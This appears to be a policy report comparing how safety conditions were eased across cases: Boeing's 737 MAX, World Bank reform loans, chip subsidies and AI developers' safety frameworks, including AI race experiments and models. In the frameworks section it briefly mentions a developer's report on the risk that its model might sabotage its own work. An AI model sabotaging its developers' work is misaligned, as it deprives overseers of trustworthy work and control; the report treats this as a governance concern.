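| The same day, hours later | Boeing asks to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA agrees, and the officials responsible don't know about the redesign |
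| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about MCAS and faulty sensor data after a test flight | Colleagues discount the concerns, and the representative does not tell the FAA |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a failure within four seconds. The simulator test should have made Boeing question that assumption, but the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, said that when he approved the redesign he didn't know about the test, or that MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Teal said he relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

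Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, conceded in 2019 that this was a mistake. Boeing told the House committee that it had not been required to share the documents containing the test result. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA rules. If they are right, Boeing met the condition as written, and the condition was too weak to keep an unsafe aircraft out of service.

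In another case, Boeing delivered aircraft that did not match the certified design. A cockpit alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing noticed the fault in August 2017 and, with a representative's consent, planned to fix it in 2020. By October 2018 it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault and had told neither the FAA nor the airlines. Elwell said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to provide it once it was part of the approved design. As of September 2020, the committee knew of no FAA action to penalise Boeing for this.

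### The crashes and the official inquiries

On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX on a flight to Jakarta because a newly fitted sensor was giving false readings. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew in the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

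In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, arguing that it lacked the data to justify a grounding. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

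The official inquiries disagree about how much blame belongs to the design. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events but other failures had to follow for the crash to happen. Ethiopia's investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by false sensor data, as the probable cause of the second crash, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

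The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, objected to parts of the Ethiopian report. Ethiopia had left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). It thought that a bird had probably hit the sensor, and that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

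The NTSB may be right about the crew, but its explanation of the sensor fault, a bird strike, makes relying on a single sensor look worse, because a bird can hit any aircraft. Boeing's changes to MCAS also suggest that a safer design had been available. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree and only once per event, and pilots can always override it with the control column.

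It is unclear how far haste was to blame, because investigators can only sometimes establish why people acted. The minutes of June 2013 link the description of MCAS directly to the cost of certification and training, which is strong evidence that commercial pressure affected what Boeing emphasised to the FAA. The committee reported no such reason for the single sensor or the missing failure analysis, and engineers with plenty of time can also misjudge a risk. The committee also could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign of MCAS with its removal from the manual a few hours later.

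Speed probably contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, but researchers cannot tell from two crashes of one model how often the same pressure does no harm. Because inquiries are held only after accidents, estimating how much speed raises the risk would also require similar records for rushed airliners that never crashed.

### The 2020 act and its deadline

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the FAA a role in choosing which company employees could represent the agency, and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work. The act also required a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture.

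A clause in the 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying any more airliners without modern cockpit alerts after 27 December 2022. Since 1982, most newly designed airliners have had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without one. The FAA had granted the MAX an exception after Boeing argued that installing the system would be impractical and expensive. The system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

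By that date the FAA had not certified the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Boeing argued that pilots who fly several versions are safer if the cockpits match, and its chief executive suggested that the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of crash victims opposed an extension. Congress exempted both models in the spending law of 29 December 2022, which also tightened accelerated approval of medicines.

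In return, Congress required every MAX to have a further source of angle data to check the sensors against and a way for pilots to silence false stall and speed warnings. Newly built aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and aircraft already in service must have them starting three years after certification.

Congress lifted the original condition before Boeing met it, under pressure from a deadline Congress itself had set. But the new requirements deal more directly with the kind of failure that caused the crashes, and they also cover the hundreds of MAX aircraft already flying, which the original condition would not have done. The exchange was reasonable, provided that the improvements are made.

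The timetable is its weak point, because the deadline for improving the aircraft depends on when the FAA certifies the MAX 10. In May 2026 Boeing was still waiting for both certifications and expected them by the end of the year, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA approuve la cadence à 47 Boeing 737 MAX par mois* (2026). If the FAA certified the MAX 10 in December 2026, airlines could fly unimproved aircraft until December 2029, and any further delay to certification would push that date back. The long wait also weakens the case for the exemption, because Boeing had more than three extra years in which it might have fitted modern alerts to the two models, though nobody knew in 2022 that it would have that time.

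### A limit of 38 aircraft a month

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection. On 24 January the FAA (2024) announced that it would not allow Boeing to expand MAX production, which was limited to 38 aircraft a month, until it was "satisfied" that Boeing had resolved its quality problems.

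This limit had a lifting criterion from the start, though the FAA published no number for Boeing to reach. A six-week audit then found faults in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes and handled and stored parts. The FAA gave the company 90 days to produce a plan. In May the FAA (2024) listed what the plan had to cover:

- a stronger system for managing safety, including reports from employees
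- simpler procedures and clearer work instructions
- closer oversight of suppliers
- better training
- more internal audits

Senior FAA officials met Boeing every week to review its quality measurements, and the agency put more inspectors in the factories.

Boeing wanted to build faster because aircraft deliveries bring in much of its revenue. The government also had an interest in faster production after President Trump returned to office, since he made aircraft orders a prominent part of trade agreements, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. The production limit still outlasted the president and the FAA administrator who were in office when it began. The new administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in 2025 that the review might not be as fast as Boeing would like, according to American Machinist's *FAA Holding Up Boeing’s Production Rate*.

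For more than a year, quality problems and a strike probably held Boeing's production down more than the limit did. The company said it reached the limit of 38 planes a month only in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

The FAA eased its restrictions in steps. It had been issuing the safety certificate for every new MAX itself, but from 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch production more closely. On 17 October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. In May 2026 Boeing passed a further review and began moving to 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

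Each time production rose, the FAA said its inspectors had conducted "extensive reviews" of Boeing's production lines. To check the FAA's conclusion, an outsider would need both the quality measurements Boeing showed the agency each week, such as defects found per aircraft, and the level the agency was looking for. The FAA also withheld details of its 2024 audit because an investigation was still open.

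The increases were probably warranted. The FAA set the test in advance, and someone other than Boeing applied it. The increases were small and months apart, which gave inspectors time to spot new problems, and the agency kept the power to refuse the next increase. But the public has to trust the FAA's judgement of Boeing, which the agency had misjudged before.

Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has since given some indirect evidence that the changes in the factory are real. The company once hoped to build 57 MAX aircraft a month at its main plant in Renton, near Seattle. Ortberg said in May 2026 that it could not do so "with our current safety and quality processes", so Boeing was opening another production line in nearby Everett.

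## Conditions on public money: development loans and chip subsidies

The FAA could hold Boeing to 38 aircraft a month because Boeing needed its permission for every increase. A funder, by contrast, has leverage over a recipient only while some of the money is still unpaid. Since about 1980 the World Bank has lent to governments on condition that they reform their economies, and it usually paid in full even when the reform didn't happen. The United States has attached conditions to subsidies for chip factories and to land for data centres, and some of the reasons the Bank gave way apply there too.

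### Loans in exchange for reform

The World Bank lends to poorer countries for development. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries struggling to pay for imports and foreign debts. Until the 1980s, development lenders mostly financed investments such as roads and dams. They then came to believe that bad policy held poor countries back more than lack of money did, and began to offer structural adjustment loans. To get one, a government might promise to cut its budget deficit, lower its import tariffs and sell state companies. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) found that the average loan came with about 45 conditions.

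Lenders usually pay development loans in instalments, called tranches. The borrower must meet some conditions before it gets any money, which lenders call prior actions, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. It must meet others before the second or third tranche. In theory, tranches should work well, because a lender can enforce the conditions on the next one simply by withholding the money, whereas the FDA can enforce the confirmatory trials it requires after approving a medicine only by withdrawing the approval.

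The World Bank often cancelled little of its lending to programmes that failed. In the 1980s it approved four adjustment loans to Zambia, worth $212 million in total, and cancelled less than 2% of the money. The Bank's own independent evaluators later rated three of the four programmes as failures.

The World Bank's December 1988 review of its adjustment lending found that borrowing governments had made about 60% of the agreed policy changes. They did better on energy policy (80%) than on trade, industry and agriculture (55%), and they changed prices more readily than they built institutions. But the Bank eventually paid out almost all adjustment loans in full, so a government that did 60% of what it had promised could expect roughly the same money as one that did everything.

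### Why lenders pay anyway

Villanger (2003) asks why a government that badly needs aid would fail to comply when it could lose the money. The most likely answer is that the government doesn't believe the threat.

Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, traces the problem to the way aid agencies make decisions. A parliament or board first allocates money to a country, and officials decide later whether to pay it out. By then the money usually has no other use. If an official withholds $50 million from a government that broke its promises, the money does not go to a better-run country, and the agency still has it at the end of the year. A former chief economist of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, wrote that boards and parliamentary committees notice unspent money and may cut the next year's budget. He added that most of the people responsible for a project will have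 moved to other jobs by the time anyone evaluates it.

Research on Sida by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, which Svensson cites, supports this. Only 2% of the staff they interviewed said promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. Many country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months, and it was not unusual for division chiefs to come up with their own projects at the end of the year to spend more. Drug regulators also hurry to finish work in December, but aid officials are under pressure to spend then, so the easy decision is to pay. Sida is only one agency, and Svensson acknowledges that most evidence on such incentives is anecdotal or comes from case studies.

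Officials can have better motives for paying. If a lender stops a loan because a finance minister kept a tariff, the cuts may fall on clinics and schools. A lender may also fear that a country it cuts off will default on its earlier loans. *The Political Economy of Conditionality*, by the economist Christopher Kilby, lists both motives among the usual explanations for weak enforcement, as "short-sighted altruism" and "defensive lending". In both cases the lender has the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Threatening to stop the loan makes sense when the lender grants it, but carrying out the threat later does not, and the borrower can see this from the start.

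The people who pay for aid are also badly placed to object. Swedish taxpayers can't see whether a reform in Zambia worked, but they can see how much Sweden gives, so politicians compete over the size of the budget. Zambians, who can see the results, can't vote in Sweden. Consultants and suppliers in the donor country profit from the spending and can lobby the politicians who approve it.

### What predicts reform

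Dollar and Svensson tested whether lenders could make reform more likely by working harder. They started with 272 World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and found political data for 220 of the programmes and nearly complete data for 182. The Bank's evaluators had judged each programme by whether the main reform had taken place, not by counting conditions, and rated 36% as failures.

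| | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Government came to power in a democratic election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Conditions per loan | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of staff time spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

The two groups had almost the same number of conditions and almost the same loan size, but their politics differed. In Dollar and Svensson's model, a newly elected government had a 95% chance of carrying out its reform, all else equal, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. How the conditions were split between the start of the loan and later tranches had no effect.

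Failed programmes got about 50% more supervision than successful ones. Dollar and Svensson attribute this to the Bank sending more staff to loans that are already going wrong. To separate cause from effect, they looked at differences in staff time that came from features such as a country's region, population and income, which did not themselves seem to affect reform. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect. They concluded that lenders should look for governments that already want to reform, because lenders can't make a government want to.

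This conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The political variables predicted the outcome correctly for 75% of programmes, but predicting success for every programme would have been correct for 64%. Dollar and Svensson also tested the model on the same programmes they had used to build it, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. The corrected estimates of the effect of staff time are imprecise, too. For preparation, the margin of error is about three times as wide as before the correction and easily includes the benefit that the simple comparison suggested. Staff time may therefore have helped without the study detecting it.

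Dollar and Svensson also point out that all the programmes they studied came with loans, so they could not test whether conditional lending is better than none. A government that sincerely wants to reform might use the conditions to commit itself, much as a country does when it joins the World Trade Organization. Investors would then have more reason to trust the reform. But accepting conditions is a weak signal if more than a third of programmes fail and the lender usually pays anyway.

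### Favoured borrowers and contrary findings

Officials' habits do not fully explain lax enforcement, because the World Bank was stricter with some countries than with others. Kilby studied the Bank's payments to 97 countries that received adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. He found that it enforced its conditions more vigorously on countries that were less aligned with the United States, its most powerful member. He used economic indicators to measure compliance and votes at the United Nations to measure alignment.

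Economic indicators are a rough measure of compliance, because a government can keep all its promises and still miss its targets when export prices fall. Even so, the finding suggests that the Bank could enforce conditions when it wanted to. It also helps in interpreting Svensson's main result. He found no link, in data from 200 programmes, between whether a government reformed and how much of the promised money it received, but that average could hide some strictness towards countries without powerful allies.

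Evidence from Africa weighs against Dollar and Svensson's advice to pick likely reformers. Paloni, an economist at the University of Glasgow, found that political stability affected how well governments in sub-Saharan Africa complied with World Bank programmes too, but so did the country's income, economic conditions at home and abroad, and the size of the financial support. If economic conditions and the size of the support affect compliance, a lender that refuses to support unpromising governments may be turning away some that would have complied with more help. A lender can also choose how much to lend, but it can't choose how long a president has been in office.

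Svensson himself points out that few of the poorest countries have a working budget process and institutions that hold politicians to account, so a lender that chose only good reformers would have few poor countries to lend to. When the World Bank asked governments for national plans to reduce poverty, many focused more on completing the documents that gave them access to money than on improving how they governed.

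### Paying only after the reform

One remedy is to turn more of the conditions into prior actions. Suppose a lender wants a government to abolish a tariff on imported fertiliser. Under the older arrangement, the government promises to do so within a year and receives the first tranche. With a prior action, the government abolishes the tariff first, and the lender approves the loan and pays only after checking the new law. Because the lender doesn't rely on a promise, it never has to decide whether to punish a broken one.

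Tighter preconditions, or prior actions, helped persuade governments to take the steps required to get the money, according to *The “Perestroika Of Aid”?* (1999), a critique of the World Bank and the IMF by the campaign group Bretton Woods Project. But governments often reversed these reforms after the programme ended, and still did not meet the less central conditions.

A government that restores the fertiliser tariff can even offer to abolish it again in exchange for the next loan. A prior action therefore works best for something difficult to undo, such as selling a company, and worst for something a government must keep doing, such as holding down its deficit. Prior actions also do little to reduce the pressure to spend. An official who needs to make a loan by December can accept a smaller prior action, or count something the government had already decided to do. This may partly explain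 why Dollar and Svensson found no benefit from moving conditions forward.

### Making borrowers compete

*Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (Svensson, 2003) proposes a remedy for the pressure to spend. The lender promises a fixed sum to a group of countries without saying how much each will get. It later divides the money according to how well each country has reformed relative to the others.

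For example, a lender has $200 million for two countries, A and B. Reform costs each government the equivalent of $30 million in lost revenue and political trouble. If the lender has promised each government $100 million whether or not it reforms, a government that reforms ends up with $70 million instead of $100 million. Neither will reform unless it has other reasons to.

Now suppose the lender shares out the $200 million at the end. If only one country reforms, that country gets $150 million and the other gets $50 million. If they do equally well or badly, each gets $100 million. After subtracting the cost of reform, they end up with these amounts, in millions of dollars:

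| | B reforms | B does not reform |
|---|---|---|
| A reforms | A 70, B 70 | A 120, B 50 |
| A does not reform | A 50, B 120 | A 100, B 100 |

A is better off reforming whether or not B does. A gets 70 instead of 50 if B reforms, and 120 instead of 100 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both reform.

The lender's threat is now credible because the lender spends the whole $200 million in every case. Taking $50 million from B no longer leaves money unspent at the end of the year, and it lets the lender help poor people in A. Comparing the countries also helps the lender judge effort. If the price of copper, which both export, falls and both miss their targets, the lender can still see which did more.

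One weakness in this example is that both governments would be better off if neither reformed ($100 million each) than if both did ($70 million each), so they have a reason to agree not to reform and split the money. Svensson assumed that borrowers would not collude, and recommended more research on this. To the objection that countries would not know how much money to expect, he replied that competition should reduce this uncertainty if the same shocks hit all of them. To the objection that such a contest would cost too much, he replied that a lender can limit the cost by putting only part of its money into it. But a smaller prize has less effect. If the winner got $120 million and the loser $80 million, reforming would gain a government $20 million but cost it $30 million, so neither would reform.

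Managers inside the agency might resist as well, because they would lose control over payments to the countries they manage. The contest also has no minimum standard, so both governments get paid if both do nothing, and one wins if it does slightly less badly than the other. Somebody still has to decide who did better, which gives a powerful member of the World Bank another chance to favor its allies.

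### Finding out where the money went

Lenders can't enforce a condition if they don't know whether the borrower has met it. In the early 1990s, Uganda's government paid primary schools a grant for every pupil, using a great deal of donor money. The World Bank, which helped to monitor the programme, relied on accounts from central ministries, which showed regular payments reaching the poor as well as the rich. A survey of 250 schools then found that they had received, on average, only 13% of the grant between 1991 and 1995, and that most had received nothing. Local officials and politicians had kept the rest or spent it on political activities.

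After the survey became public, the government began publishing the amounts and dates of payments in newspapers so that head teachers and parents could complain if the money didn't arrive. By 2001, schools received an average of 80% of what they were due. Svensson, who worked on the surveys, attributes a significant part of the improvement to the newspaper campaign, though other things in Uganda were changing too.

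The campaign worked because it informed people who wanted the money to arrive and were close enough to check. In Tanzania, where a survey found similar losses, the pressure came from Norway, a donor country. Norwegian news media discussed the findings, and the country's auditor general began to investigate whether the embassy should have kept paying.

### Grants and land for computing power

The American government's support for computing power includes grants for chip factories and land for data centres. Intel's grant under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States, depended on milestones until August 2025. The government then took shares in Intel and paid out sooner.

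Milestones work like tranches, since the government keeps part of the money until the company has done the next part of the work. Shares protect taxpayers by bringing in money if Intel prospers, but they don't oblige it to build a particular factory by a particular date. They also change the government's incentives, because a shareholder that withholds money from a struggling company lowers the value of its own shares. Although taxpayers got something in return, replacing the milestones with shares eroded the conditions on the money, unless Intel had already met the milestones or they had become unnecessary.

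The conditions on federal land disappeared more completely when President Trump revoked Biden's order on data centres in July 2025. No data centre built under the order could have been running by then, so nobody found out whether officials would have enforced the terms on operation. The order's target date for starting construction would have made it hard for an official to delay a lease over a weak security plan.

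Trump removed the conditions, whereas development lenders mostly kept theirs and paid even when borrowers didn't meet them. Repeal is at least public, but the World Bank's written conditions looked as strict as ever, and researchers needed data on hundreds of loans to show how little they affected payment.

The evidence from lending suggests that once officials have promised public money to a computing project by name, they will probably pay it, especially if their superiors judge them by how much they build. Trump's replacement order encourages this focus on quantity because its thresholds for investment and electrical load measure size, as aid budgets do, and a project can meet them without being secure.

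Companies will also tend to meet the conditions that suit them. A developer has its own reasons to protect its model weights from theft, but fewer to match its power use with clean electricity every hour or to let a government agency test its models. If every company meets the security condition, officials may credit the condition for security measures that the companies would have taken anyway.

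Kilby's finding suggests that companies with friends in government will get easier terms. The cabinet secretaries who can designate projects under Trump's order could let a favoured company bypass the other criteria, though they may use this power sensibly.

### Where the comparison fails

A company is easier to hold to its promises than a country. The World Bank cannot force a country to keep a tariff reform, but the American government can write repayment into a grant, sue a company in American courts and end a lease on federal land. Many of a company's results are also easier to check. An inspector can see whether a factory exists, while economists may disagree about whether a country has liberalised its trade. This advantage is smaller for the conditions that matter most for safety, because an inspector at a data centre can count the guards but can't see whether an employee has copied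 a model's weights.

Withholding a subsidy from a company also does less harm to the poor than withholding a development loan. Construction workers may still lose their jobs, and the government may worry that a delay will help China. A minister who believes the country is in a race therefore has a reason to pay that a lender to Zambia did not have.

Companies also have more influence over their funder than borrowing governments do. A government that borrows from the World Bank usually can't lobby the lender's politicians or promise jobs in their districts, as an American company can. A subsidised company is like the borrower and the aid supplier combined, since it has to meet the conditions and can also press officials to relax them. The richest companies can also build on private land with their own money, so they won't apply for public land or a subsidy if the conditions cost more than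 it is worth, whereas a government close to default has few other places to borrow.

Prior actions could still work well for some of these conditions. Biden's order let officials require a laboratory security plan with each bid, but a plan is easy to write, as the World Bank found with its poverty plans. Officials could instead require the company to pass an inspection before it received the lease or the money. They could inspect locks, staff vetting and computer networks at an existing laboratory, but not clean power at a data centre that hasn't been built yet.

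To enforce such conditions, a funder could hold back part of the money and have several companies compete for it after their first year of operation, as Svensson proposed for countries. Antitrust law would make it riskier for the companies to collude. But the funder would need to set a minimum standard first, because the more secure of two badly protected data centres may still be easy to steal from. It would also have to leave speed out of the scoring, or the companies would compete to finish first.

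## How conditions weakened across the cases

The seven cases compare as follows, with one prominent condition from each.

| Case and condition | Criterion written in advance? | Did the facts meet it? | Who eased it? | What replaced it? | Form of weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release: Mythos-class models for partners only | "Progress" on safeguards, with no measure | Yes, but almost any progress would have | Anthropic | Classifiers, 30-day data retention | Lifting |
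| Pause promises: Anthropic's promise of 2023 | Yes, adequate safeguards | Anthropic didn't claim so for future models | Anthropic's board | Delays that depend on rivals, public risk reports | Narrowing the trigger |
| Chips for China: presumed refusal of the H200 | No | Doesn't apply | President Trump | A cap, a supply test, laboratory checks, assurances | Lifting, in part |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties from August 2026 | No test for postponing them | Doesn't apply | Parliament and member states | Most of the same duties, from December 2027 | Postponing |
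| Medicines: confirmatory trials on time | Yes, proof of clinical benefit | Often, but 35 approvals had overdue trials in 2022 | The FDA | Nothing | Not enforcing |
| 737 MAX: modern cockpit alerts | No test for exempting a model | Doesn't apply | Congress | A further source of angle data, a way to silence false warnings | Waiving for two models |
| Public money: reforms promised for World Bank loans | Yes, the reform itself | About 60% of agreed changes | Bank officials | Nothing | Not enforcing |

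A written criterion was not enough to protect a condition. Anthropic, the FDA and the World Bank each had such a criterion, but each eased the condition or failed to insist on it.

People who eased a condition openly usually put something in its place, perhaps because they had to defend the change. Trump was an exception when he revoked the security terms for data centres on federal land. When the FDA let trials run late and the World Bank paid for reforms that hadn't happened, nothing replaced the conditions, because officially they were still in force.

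### Five recurring routes

Companies often reinterpret a trigger just as it is about to apply to them. OpenAI called its own rule ambiguous when it released a model that the rule seemed to cover. Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work.

Anthropic changed the trigger itself. On 10 February 2026, it struggled to rule out that a model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the lower threshold and kept a version of the higher one, as GovAI reports. Anthropic had already done some of what the lower threshold required by publishing a report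 on the risk that its latest model might sabotage its work. The timing of the change looks bad but doesn't establish why Anthropic made it.

The World Bank didn't use this route. Its conditions kept their meaning, and it paid when borrowers missed them.

Fixed rules also turn into judgements. The US government replaced its presumption against selling the H200 with case-by-case review, and Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for AI that speeds up research. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing, and that it is unclear who has the final say. Judgement can still be strict, as when the FAA held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month for almost 21 months under a test that only required the agency to be "satisfied". But outsiders find it harder to tell when someone exercising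 judgement has given in to pressure. The European Parliament did the opposite, replacing a judgement about readiness with fixed dates.

If permission comes first, people start to depend on the product before anyone enforces the condition. Makena stayed on sale for four years after its confirmatory trial failed, partly because it was the only approved treatment. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, despite estimating that the fleet could have 15 more crashes. Fable 5 is a counterexample, since the Commerce Department forced it off the market even though hundreds of millions of people had access. But it had been out for only three days, and Anthropic could switch it off centrally.

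An exemption based on rivals' conduct can grow over time. The first version of Anthropic's pause promise had a footnote that made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 makes the higher standard depend on rivals from the start. Given the footnote in the first version, critics who thought the original promise was unconditional were mistaken, though GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

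Huawei's progress was a similar argument for selling the H200. Rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. In the medicines case, a company gets no exemption from its confirmatory trial even if its rivals haven't finished theirs.

Finally, those who must meet a condition often help write it. AI developers write their own frameworks, and Chinese technology companies sent back edits to the proposed conditions on chip sales. Anthropic had no part in writing the directive on Fable 5, which may be one reason the directive was clumsy.

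### People racing in an experiment

Some of these routes depend on how competitors react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, paired them, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

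In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

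Winners, including those who tied, also risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, but losers did not. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A race lasts nine rounds on average. A player who makes the same choice every time can therefore expect to earn:

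| Player's choice | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe yields more whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, it is better to match the opponent's choice. Even at 90%, playing Unsafe against an Unsafe opponent yields 6.8, compared with 5.4 for playing Safe, although both players would get 59 if both were Safe.

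Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to gamble would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, depending on the statistical model. In another model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

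The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each further step behind. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were.

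The experiment is only weak evidence about firms. Participants played for a few pounds and had no regulators or reputations to worry about. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, which could make firms less careful than the participants. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition. Copying a rival's risks resembles the competitor clauses in developers' frameworks, but those clauses are better evidence about developers.

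In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game and found no common strategy. Models could remember the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate the payoffs.

### Why racers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain how a race can be dangerous even if everyone in it understands the danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

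A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and a disaster is now ε more likely in that case, so it loses ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

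s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams if enmity is only 0.5.

More information increases the danger. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and is also 67% if both know each other's. A leading team that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions so that it can stay ahead.

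The model assumes a single contest with one winner, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, it leaves out what teams can observe and how they coordinate over time. Both can change the result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace.

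In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) added market structure. In their model, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter the race. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk by letting it spend more on safety. If so, easing a compute condition would not always make AI more dangerous.

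Their model also challenges Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would let careless developers set the pace. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that can convincingly commit to slower, safer development should lead its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic might reply that no such commitment would convince its rivals. Nobody has tested either claim on real developers.

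### Was speed the cause?

Anthropic says it rewrote its policy because of what it had learned from using it for more than two years. The first version required tests that could detect danger with a sixfold margin of scale, and Anthropic did learn that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. But most of the changes that Zhu found in developers' existing commitments weakened them. Learning could explain this if the first versions were too strict. The burden of stricter safeguards could also explain it, since GovAI points out that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and stepped back from more demanding ones, such as protecting its model weights from governments.

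A change of government explains why the security terms for data centres on federal land disappeared and why nobody enforced the AI diffusion rule. It explains less about chip sales to China, since the Trump administration lifted its own ban on the H20. The limit on Boeing's production stayed in place after a change of president.

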